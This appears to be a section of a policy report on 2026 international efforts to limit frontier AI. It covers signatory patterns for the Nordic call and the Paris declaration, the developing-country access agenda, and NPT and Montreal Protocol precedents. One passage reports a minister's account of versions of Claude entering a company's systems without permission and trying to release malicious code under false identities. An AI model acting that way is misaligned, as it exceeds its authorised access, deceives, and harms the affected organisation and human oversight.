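The leaders also anticipated the objection that limits would protect the countries already ahead. They promised that tighter oversight would not leave some countries further behind in benefiting from AI, and their second request would give poorer countries some means of judging frontier models for themselves. The offer was modest by the G77's standards because it included no money, computing power or technology transfer, but a government that cared mainly about access would have lost nothing by accepting it.

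When an interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he admitted it was a fair question. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, he answered that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

### Who signed in September

Five of the 20 signatories belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They are 4% of the UN's 133 developing countries, counted as in the earlier votes. The other 15 are 25% of the remaining 60 UN members. On these figures, a developing country was about one-sixth as likely to sign as any other member.

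Bahrain, Singapore and the Emirates, three of the five, are rich, and the latter two have the world's highest rates of AI use. All three need the G77's access agenda less than most members do, which fits the idea that countries accept more control of AI once they have the technology. But Kenya and South Africa badly want access and signed anyway. They and another signatory, Kazakhstan, had also joined WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation.

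The list also reflects whom the sponsors knew. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed, and without that region the share of countries outside the Global South that signed falls from 25% to 17%. Thirteen of the 20 signatories are European countries, Australia or Canada. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) credits Stubb and Støre with the appeal but does not describe how they drafted it, so it is unclear whether Kenya and South Africa helped write the text or accepted a finished one. This matters because South Africa was asking that week for a part in making the rules, which an invitation to endorse a finished text would not have given it.

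A fairer comparison includes only countries that had already taken part in international talks on frontier risk. Twenty-five countries had endorsed both the Bletchley Park declaration of 2023 and the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024. Three of the ten developing countries in this group (30%) signed the September call, namely Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Six of the other 15 (40%) signed it, a small difference in groups of this size. Much of the sixfold gap therefore seems to come from the many developing countries that had not been invited to the earlier talks. Those countries may have known little about the call or had no official free to study it.

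The seven that dropped away were Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Nine others also dropped away, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists those four, China and India as the main absentees. It also puts the number of signatory countries at 21 on 22 September, one more than Finland had announced. The difference could reflect a late endorsement or a different way of counting. The call stayed open to other leaders after that date.

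### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many on video. They agreed on a longer and more technical text, printed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share information about serious incidents.

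Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is close to one of the Global Call's suggested rules, a ban on building systems that people could not shut down at once. But the declaration sets no penalty for breaking the promise. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, which helped organise the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth.

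Some parts would suit developing countries. The signatories wanted to make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions. They recognised that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, which could help a country like Bangladesh seek compensation from a foreign developer. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. However, "competent national authorities" would set or recognise the safety standards. In practice, this could leave the US government to set the rules for OpenAI, and a small country would have no more say than before.

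The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories, of which only Bahrain's is from a developing country. Within a day, by 10 November, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined. The version with nine signatories also adds "verification" to the tasks that participants considered urgent.

| | September call, at launch | Paris declaration, 10 November |
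|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20, and the European Commission | 9 |
| Developing countries | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Sierra Leone |
| Share of all 133 developing countries | 4% | 2% |
| Share of the 60 other UN members | 25% | 12% |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | Common framework; independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
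| Help for countries without frontier AI | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible evaluation methods |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None; possible cooperation on incidents |
| Bans | None | None |

Of the nine foreign governments represented, only the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not sign. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of the other eight countries who joined Macron, and all eight countries are on the Dutch government's list of signatories. Only two developing countries signed because only two took part. One of them, Sierra Leone, is among the world's poorest countries.

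The Paris list also shows that a country's absence in September meant little. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but seven weeks later they signed the more detailed Paris text. Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Emirates signed the appeal but not the Paris text, and nobody would conclude that they had turned against testing. If signing either text counts, the comparison with the Bletchley and Seoul countries does become less even, since the richer group rises from six of 15 to nine, while developing countries stay at three of ten.

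A day after the Paris meeting, dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Far more governments backed it than backed the text on frontier models, perhaps because few politicians object to protecting children, and perhaps because its sponsors had invited more governments.

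### Signatures withheld

The priority on access could have weakened support for binding limits by leading governments to withhold signatures they would otherwise have given. The clearest evidence would be a government that declined to sign and cited access, or fear of exclusion, as its reason. Such a government might also have offered to sign in return for money or technology.

There is no public case of either. This is some evidence that governments have not withheld support as a bargaining tactic, because the tactic requires letting the other side know. A government could have told Finnish or Norwegian diplomats privately, but developing countries make most of their other demands for finance and technology in public.

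Pakistan comes closest, since its foreign minister told the Security Council that slowing the frontier must not become gatekeeping, and Pakistan is on neither list. The September call's signatories promised not to widen the access gap and wanted UN members to explore an institution, which might seem to have met this condition. Pakistan may have thought the promise too vague, or Finland may never have approached it. India's absence is easier to connect with its stated views. India defends each nation's right to develop its own models, so it has reason to be careful about an institution that acts when models cross a threshold, even if that institution can only call a meeting. Nigeria had said that fear should not decide the future of AI, and better access would not remove that objection.

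Support for the New Delhi declaration, however, suggests that access attracts developing countries more than control does. Thirty-nine of them endorsed it, about eight times as many as signed the September call. Some of that gap may reflect India's advantages, since it had a summit, a large diplomatic service and an extra day to collect signatures, and it asked governments for almost nothing in return. Rich countries also signed the New Delhi text in greater numbers, but the increase was only about threefold, from 15 to 48. Some real difference in enthusiasm therefore probably remains after allowing for India's efforts.

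### Agenda time moved to capacity-building

A shift of attention would leave different evidence, such as drafts in which passages on limits shrink as passages on capacity-building grow, or meetings where time once meant for safety goes to training and finance. There is more evidence of this kind. Two of the Geneva Dialogue's four convergences were mainly about development and none were about red lines, and India openly moved its summit away from safety.

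Yet frontier risk was back on the agenda by September 2026, even though developing countries had not given up any of their demands. France called the Security Council meeting because of accidents with AI systems that summer, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained in an essay in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Barrot described how versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. That a few weeks of bad news could bring the subject before the Security Council suggests that the access agenda had been only a weak obstacle to discussing it.

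The September call also suggests that access and limits do not have to compete for space. In 250 words, its signatories dealt with access in one clause and part of one request, and still had room for mandatory testing and capability thresholds. Campaigners for limits did not see capacity-building as a competing goal either. After the Security Council meeting, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the calls for capacity-building, pacing and coordination. Aguirre's complaint was that the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions.

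A speech can cover both access and limits, but a small delegation that spends a week of negotiations on the Global Fund cannot also draft a paragraph on self-replicating systems. The most likely example of access displacing work on limits is the plan for consultations on an AI governance resolution, which negotiators dropped from the 2025 drafts on the Global Dialogue, but no public evidence links that change to the G77.

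### Cover for the powers that opposed limits

A powerful government that does not want limits can let other countries raise the objections. If developing countries' demands served this purpose, the United States or China might have cited them when refusing an agreement, or backed a text about access to avoid one about control.

The United States hardly needed developing countries' focus on access to resist binding limits, since its officials rejected global governance of AI for their own reasons. The New Delhi summit is a partial exception, because the United States could join a broad international declaration there without accepting anything about frontier risk. It might have refused to sign a stronger declaration, as it had in Paris a year earlier, but that would have left it visibly outside the majority.

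China benefited more. It was courting developing countries through WAICO, and it lost no obvious support among them by staying off both the September and Paris lists. If the G77 had asked for capability limits as insistently as it asked for technology transfer, China would have had to disappoint those governments or accept some restraint on its own companies. The priority on access may therefore have unintentionally reduced the pressure on China to accept limits. This effect is almost impossible to measure, because China did not have to explain its position without that pressure.

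### Whether the effect was decisive

If developing countries' priorities had prevented an agreement, either developing countries would have blocked limits that the states with frontier developers were ready to accept, or a binding draft would have failed because too few developing countries voted for it.

The United States was not ready for binding limits, and it refused even the non-binding Paris declaration after taking part in the discussion. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris, while Google and Meta did not. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that several heads of AI companies had recently said development should slow down, but companies cannot ratify a treaty. States had not opened negotiations on limits for frontier AI by December 2026, so developing countries had no draft to vote down. Barrot, a supporter of regulation, described the September session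 as the first stage of an effort that would take time.

If every developing country except China had signed the September call, more than 140 countries would have backed it, and the General Assembly would probably have passed a resolution to begin talks on an institution. But the Scientific Panel estimates that about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China, so any limit that didn't include those two countries would have missed nearly all of the systems it was meant to cover.

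The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest precedent for this scenario. Developing countries overwhelmingly supported steps towards a treaty, but Russia and the United States still prevented negotiations on a binding one. If Southern support was not enough to secure binding limits on weapons that most of the world already wanted to restrict, it seems unlikely to have been enough for frontier models.

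The strongest argument on the other side is that a coalition for limits could have mattered in the longer run. American policy changes with administrations, as it did between the Seoul and Paris summits, and a future president might again be willing to talk. China's government cares what developing countries think and is more open than the American government to discussing human control. If a large group of countries had asked for the same narrow limits for several years, a future American president would have something to join, and China would find it awkward to stay out. The G77 put its effort into access instead of building that group. The harm may therefore fall mostly on later negotiations, and its extent depends on how the leading powers would have responded to pressure they never faced.

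The same reasoning applies to rich countries, three quarters of which did not sign the September call either. Britain and France have more diplomats and AI experts than almost any G77 member, but neither had put forward a list of prohibited capabilities. Norway and Finland organised an appeal but chose not to ask for bans. If the lack of a coalition is part of the explanation, the governments most able to build one share the responsibility.

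### What a Southern majority could do alone

Developing countries can negotiate a treaty without the great powers' permission. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open talks on banning nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, but 122 governments, most of them from developing countries, adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 after about four weeks of negotiations. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 member states.

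On paper, developing countries have the votes for something similar on AI. The 133 countries make up 69% of the UN's members, just over the two thirds the General Assembly requires for important questions. In the 2025 committee vote on autonomous weapons, 106 of them voted yes, enough for a simple majority even if every other UN member had voted no. A ban on frontier systems would attract fewer votes, since China and India would probably oppose it, but the mandate for the nuclear talks did not need unanimity either.

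No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and it has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters credit it with strengthening the view that nuclear weapons are illegitimate and with leading some banks and pension funds to stop investing in the companies that make them. Members also agreed to help victims of nuclear use and testing. An AI treaty that the leading AI countries did not join could likewise state a norm, and it could stop a developer from moving risky work to a member country with weak regulation, but it would not stop the same work inside the United States or China.

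The governments behind an AI treaty would have commercial influence that those behind the nuclear ban lack. AI companies want customers in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, whereas nuclear powers do not sell warheads to the countries that object to them. Treaty members could refuse to buy or license models whose developers had not accepted outside testing. If India joined, this would close a very large market to those developers.

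To use that influence, however, members would have to threaten to cut off their own access to AI. A health ministry that has just begun to use an American model would lose it or switch to a Chinese open-weight model. The threat might also be weak, because frontier companies probably earn most of their money in rich countries. The priority on access therefore makes developing countries reluctant to use their main source of influence, and this is probably the main way it holds back limits. It did not prevent any agreement among the leading states.

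Governments buy a lot of software, and as an easier first step, several of them could agree to favour suppliers that have signed the Paris commitments on independent evaluation and shutdown. OpenAI and Microsoft would already formally qualify, and Google and Meta would have a reason to sign. This would need no treaty and would leave most products available, but it would be much weaker than a ban and would not cover systems that a company never sells.

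### Türkiye's convention and Britain's G20 plan

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue", and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. No other government made that request in the September speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix surveyed. Türkiye belongs to neither the G77 nor the European Union and is not a frontier power, so it could speak to both sides. Its foreign minister also signed the September call.

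A convention could omit red lines and, like the Council of Europe's treaty, set only general duties that each country applies as it sees fit. Even so, a resolution to begin negotiations would fill the largest gap in the evidence, because every developing country would have to vote and many would explain their votes. The case that the priority on access weakened support for limits would be much stronger if most of the G77 refused to begin until someone paid for the Global Fund, and very weak if they voted yes and the United States voted no.

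Britain is taking a narrower approach. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards. After the Paris meeting, Britain repeated that it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

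The G20 includes the United States and China, which a majority at the UN cannot compel to negotiate. Seven of its 19 member countries belong to the G77 or, in China's case, work with it: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Nearly all are large economies, and several hope to build their own models. Poorer African countries would have to rely on the African Union's seat, and Pakistan and Bangladesh have no seat. Pakistan had asked for decisions to be made in UN forums open to every state.

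The G20 also works by consensus, so Burnham will need American agreement. India faced the same problem in New Delhi and got a text full of voluntary measures. British officials may find developing countries easier to satisfy, because a promise of evaluation results, training and some computing power would meet several of their requests. Capacity-building would not answer Washington's objection to global governance.

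## Agreements that combined limits with access to technology

Several older treaties won developing countries' support for limits by promising them technology, money or extra time. The two main examples, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, had very different results. In the NPT, the nuclear powers made promises without amounts or deadlines, and other members still complain about those promises. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid into a fund that has spent $3.9 billion, and the world has almost stopped using the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

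### The nuclear bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. In return they received two main promises, which appear in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

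- **Article IV:** Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must do so, with consideration for developing areas.
- **Article VI:** Every member must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament.

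Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but nobody can measure whether members have kept the promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology. Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Article V promised members without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The technology never became practical, so the promise was worth almost nothing. A promise of access to a particular AI model could also lose its value within a year or two.

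It is hard to tell how much these promises contributed to the treaty's wide membership. Many countries feared a neighbour getting nuclear weapons more than they wanted a reactor, and might have joined anyway. Members also had some leverage at first, because they would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

The nuclear powers have only partly kept their promises. The IAEA runs technical cooperation projects in developing countries but funds them largely through voluntary contributions. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, yet all five recognised nuclear powers still have warheads. In May 2026, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation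 Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the collapse on a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and the lack of new steps on disarmament on the five powers. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the 2015 conference failed over the Middle East and the 2022 conference over Ukraine, so broken promises on disarmament are only part of the treaty's problems.

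### "Nuclear apartheid" and export controls

India never signed the NPT. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), an article in an American journal. He argued that the treaty's 1995 extension had made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever, and that India could not accept a system that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". He wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all countries.

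Some South Asian critics did not believe this. A writer in Himal Southasian said the tests had nothing to do with such "principled" arguments and contradicted India's own view that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Singh also wrote at length about the threat from China and Pakistan. Whether India's main motive was fairness or security, cheaper reactors would not have changed its mind. Subsidised computing power might likewise do little to win India's support for a limit on AI models, because India defends each nation's right to build its own. India would be more likely to support a limit that also stopped those in the lead.

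Export controls caused a separate dispute. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules and chooses its own members. Many developing countries have argued ever since that these rules deny them what Article IV promised. Suppliers reply that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, complained that other countries had distrusted the pursuit of peaceful nuclear technology for decades, though some of that distrust arose because Iran had hidden an enrichment plant.

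In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that a customer open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India gained access to much of the trade that other countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get, without joining or giving up its weapons. A deal offering access to AI in return for limits would lose much of its appeal if large countries could stay out and later negotiate something better.

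The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weak in other ways. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them. A country can also run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without being able to build a bomb, but the peaceful and dangerous uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues add in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that frontier models may come to support a large part of the economy, so exclusion from them would harm a country more than exclusion from nuclear technology did.

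### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosols. They gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten more years to comply. Under a stricter timetable adopted later, rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

China and India, which expected to make millions of refrigerators, stayed out despite the extra time. In 1990 governments agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the added cost of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. This is good evidence that money can persuade countries to join after they have refused, although members had also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gave both countries another reason to join.

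Developing countries also got a say over the money. According to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023), they hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the committee votes, a decision needs a majority among both donors and recipients, so neither group can impose one.

The Multilateral Fund is small for what it has achieved. Its *Pioneering environmental change* puts spending up to 2025 at $3.9 billion in 144 countries, an average of $27 million each over 35 years. The proposed Global Fund for AI would provide a similar amount, $23 million per G77 member, if it reached its target. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons, and the Ozone Secretariat says the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2016, members extended the protocol to cover HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties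 had ratified that change, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and almost all had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund gave most of its money to countries that used large amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries that used little of them received about 9% of the approved funds that the Multilateral Fund breaks down by country type. An AI fund designed to secure compliance would probably also favour India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, leaving less for Nepal or Chad.

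Donors have recently agreed to give less. The fund's budget grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund. But in November 2026 governments set the budget for the next three years at only $695 million, including $335 million carried over. New contributions will fall from about $175 million a year to $120 million. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

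An AI agreement would be harder to design for three reasons:

- **Substitutes:** A factory that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators, and the fund could pay for the new equipment. A country that gives up a powerful AI model may have no equivalent, and its loss is growth that never happens, which is much harder to price.
- **Extra time:** Ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so small users could safely continue for ten years. A single AI system might cause a disaster, and a country with a ten-year exemption could attract the developers that the limit was meant to stop. A grace period would work better for paperwork and testing rules.
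- **Monitoring:** Scientists can measure banned chemicals in the air. At the 2026 meeting, governments discussed why the atmosphere contained more of one gas, HFC-23, than reported emissions could explain. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, although its use of chips and electricity might give it away.

### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The treaties banning biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) also include promises of access. Article X of the biological convention and Article XI of the chemical one require members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and not to hamper one another's economic development. Neither article created anything like the Multilateral Fund. A group of mostly Western suppliers, the Australia Group, continued to coordinate export controls, and many developing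 countries objected. India eventually joined the group in 2018.

Both bans treat every member alike, which made them easier to accept than the NPT. India was an original party to both, which Singh attributed to India's support for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament. The chemical convention also forbids toxic chemicals based on their purpose, so a pesticide factory can stay open. This approach is a useful precedent for limits on how people use AI, but less so for limits on capabilities, because an AI model able to help design a nerve agent has that ability whatever its owner intends.

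*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules, partly because both have inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with illustrative numbers helps explain when a government would accept a limit on AI. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and expects AI to add 4, in line with the IMF's estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa. A proposed limit would delay a quarter of that gain, costing the country 1. It would also reduce the chance of a disaster costing 50 by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 (1% of 50). The country would lose 0.5 overall, so its government refuses the limit.

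A transfer worth 0.6 would turn the country's loss into a gain of 0.1. The country would also gain without a transfer if its government believed that the limit reduced the chance of disaster by three percentage points. The protection would then be worth 1.5, and the country would gain 0.5.

In the example so far, the agreement fails unless this country signs. If the others go ahead anyway, the country gets the protection without accepting the limits, which economists call free-riding. The last column of the table gives its gain in that case.

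| Terms | Country signs | No agreement | Others go ahead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer, risk falls by one point | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Transfer of 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| No transfer, risk falls by three points | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Transfer of 1.2 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.5 |

Only the transfer of 1.2 makes signing better than free-riding. In general, a country signs if *t* + *qL* > *c*, where *t* is what it receives only by signing, *q* is how much its own signature reduces the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss in a disaster and *c* is the cost of the limit. A country without a frontier developer has a *q* close to zero, so it will sign only if the transfer exceeds the cost. A government convinced that AI is dangerous may approve of other countries' restraint, but it still has little reason to accept a costly limit itself.

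If a poor country's signature would hardly reduce the danger, donors also have little reason to pay the country to sign until companies could move risky work there.

A narrower limit would make the problem much smaller. If a ban on models that help with biological weapons delayed only 1% of the country's gain from AI, the loss would be 0.04 and a transfer of 0.05 would be enough. Supporters of stricter agreements accept that the loss could be larger, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists forgone short-term economic benefits as a possible side effect of its proposal.

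The other members could instead punish countries that stay out. Suppose they cut off chip exports and this lowered the country's payoff by 1.2. Its payoff would then be −0.7 if it stayed out and −0.5 if it signed. It would sign, but be worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement.

### Proposals to share AI's benefits

Researchers have proposed both rewards and penalties to get countries to accept limits. The most detailed study of rewards is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. It suggests that frontier countries could share computing power, money or access to models, and could offer these only to countries that join international safety efforts. The September 2026 call by Finland and Norway added expertise in evaluating models to this list, but did not make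 it a reward for accepting limits.

| What would be shared | Who might pay | Risk of wider access | Likely objection from recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Governments, charities, cloud companies | Someone trains a dangerous model | The provider can monitor it or withdraw it |
| Access to models | Developers, or governments through subsidies | Misuse; nobody can recall an open-weight model | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
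| Money | Developers, taxpayers or an international fund | Little direct risk | Donors may break their promises |
| Evaluation expertise | Governments and AI institutes | Test details could help someone evade the tests | It brings no computing power or income |

Money is the most flexible of these, but it is hard to raise. AI companies could promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, as the Windfall Clause proposes. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The precedents are discouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. OpenAI capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to a non-profit, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

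The sums under discussion would not pay for developing frontier AI either. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projection that one leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027, nearly all of the $3 billion target for the Global Fund for AI. The same money would go much further if spent on internet connections and on narrow tools for health or farming, which Dennis and colleagues recommend as low-risk places to start.

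Sharing the most capable systems is riskier because more people could misuse them and extra competitors could pressure developers to cut safety testing. Nuclear history supports the concern about misuse. India's 1974 test depended on a reactor supplied in good faith, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that an early programme to spread nuclear technology sped up the proliferation the world now faces. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping models on their own servers, and cloud companies could check how customers use shared computing power.

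However, critics in developing countries object to these safeguards, among other things. Dennis and colleagues cite Jai Vipra, an Indian policy researcher, on how outside monitoring could stop recipients from using shared computing power for their own goals. They also acknowledge that a frontier country could restrict exports and then offer to relax the restrictions in return for political concessions, or threaten to withdraw its models once another country's public services depended on them. They give the NPT as an example of reasonable safety rules that created lasting inequality.

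Several proposals depend more on penalties:

- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources to attract members, and describes a scheme in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would limit outsiders' access to the most advanced chips.
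- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

These would reduce free-riding, but they come close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. A country that signed mainly to keep buying chips would have the same grievance as many NPT members. An important difference from the NPT is that the draft treaty forbids every member, including those that now lead in AI, to build superintelligence.

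A reward for signing also works only if countries cannot get the same thing elsewhere. An American offer of model access in return for accepting limits would be worth little to a health ministry that could download a good Chinese model for free. Frontier systems, computing power and cash would still be attractive, but the leading countries are least willing to share these.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers get frontier AI without such a bargain. They would pool their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models, with guaranteed access for members. One of the 29 authors, K. VijayRaghavan, is a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. India could contribute a lot to such a partnership, but most G77 members have little computing power or specialised staff to offer and would depend on the partners' willingness to share.
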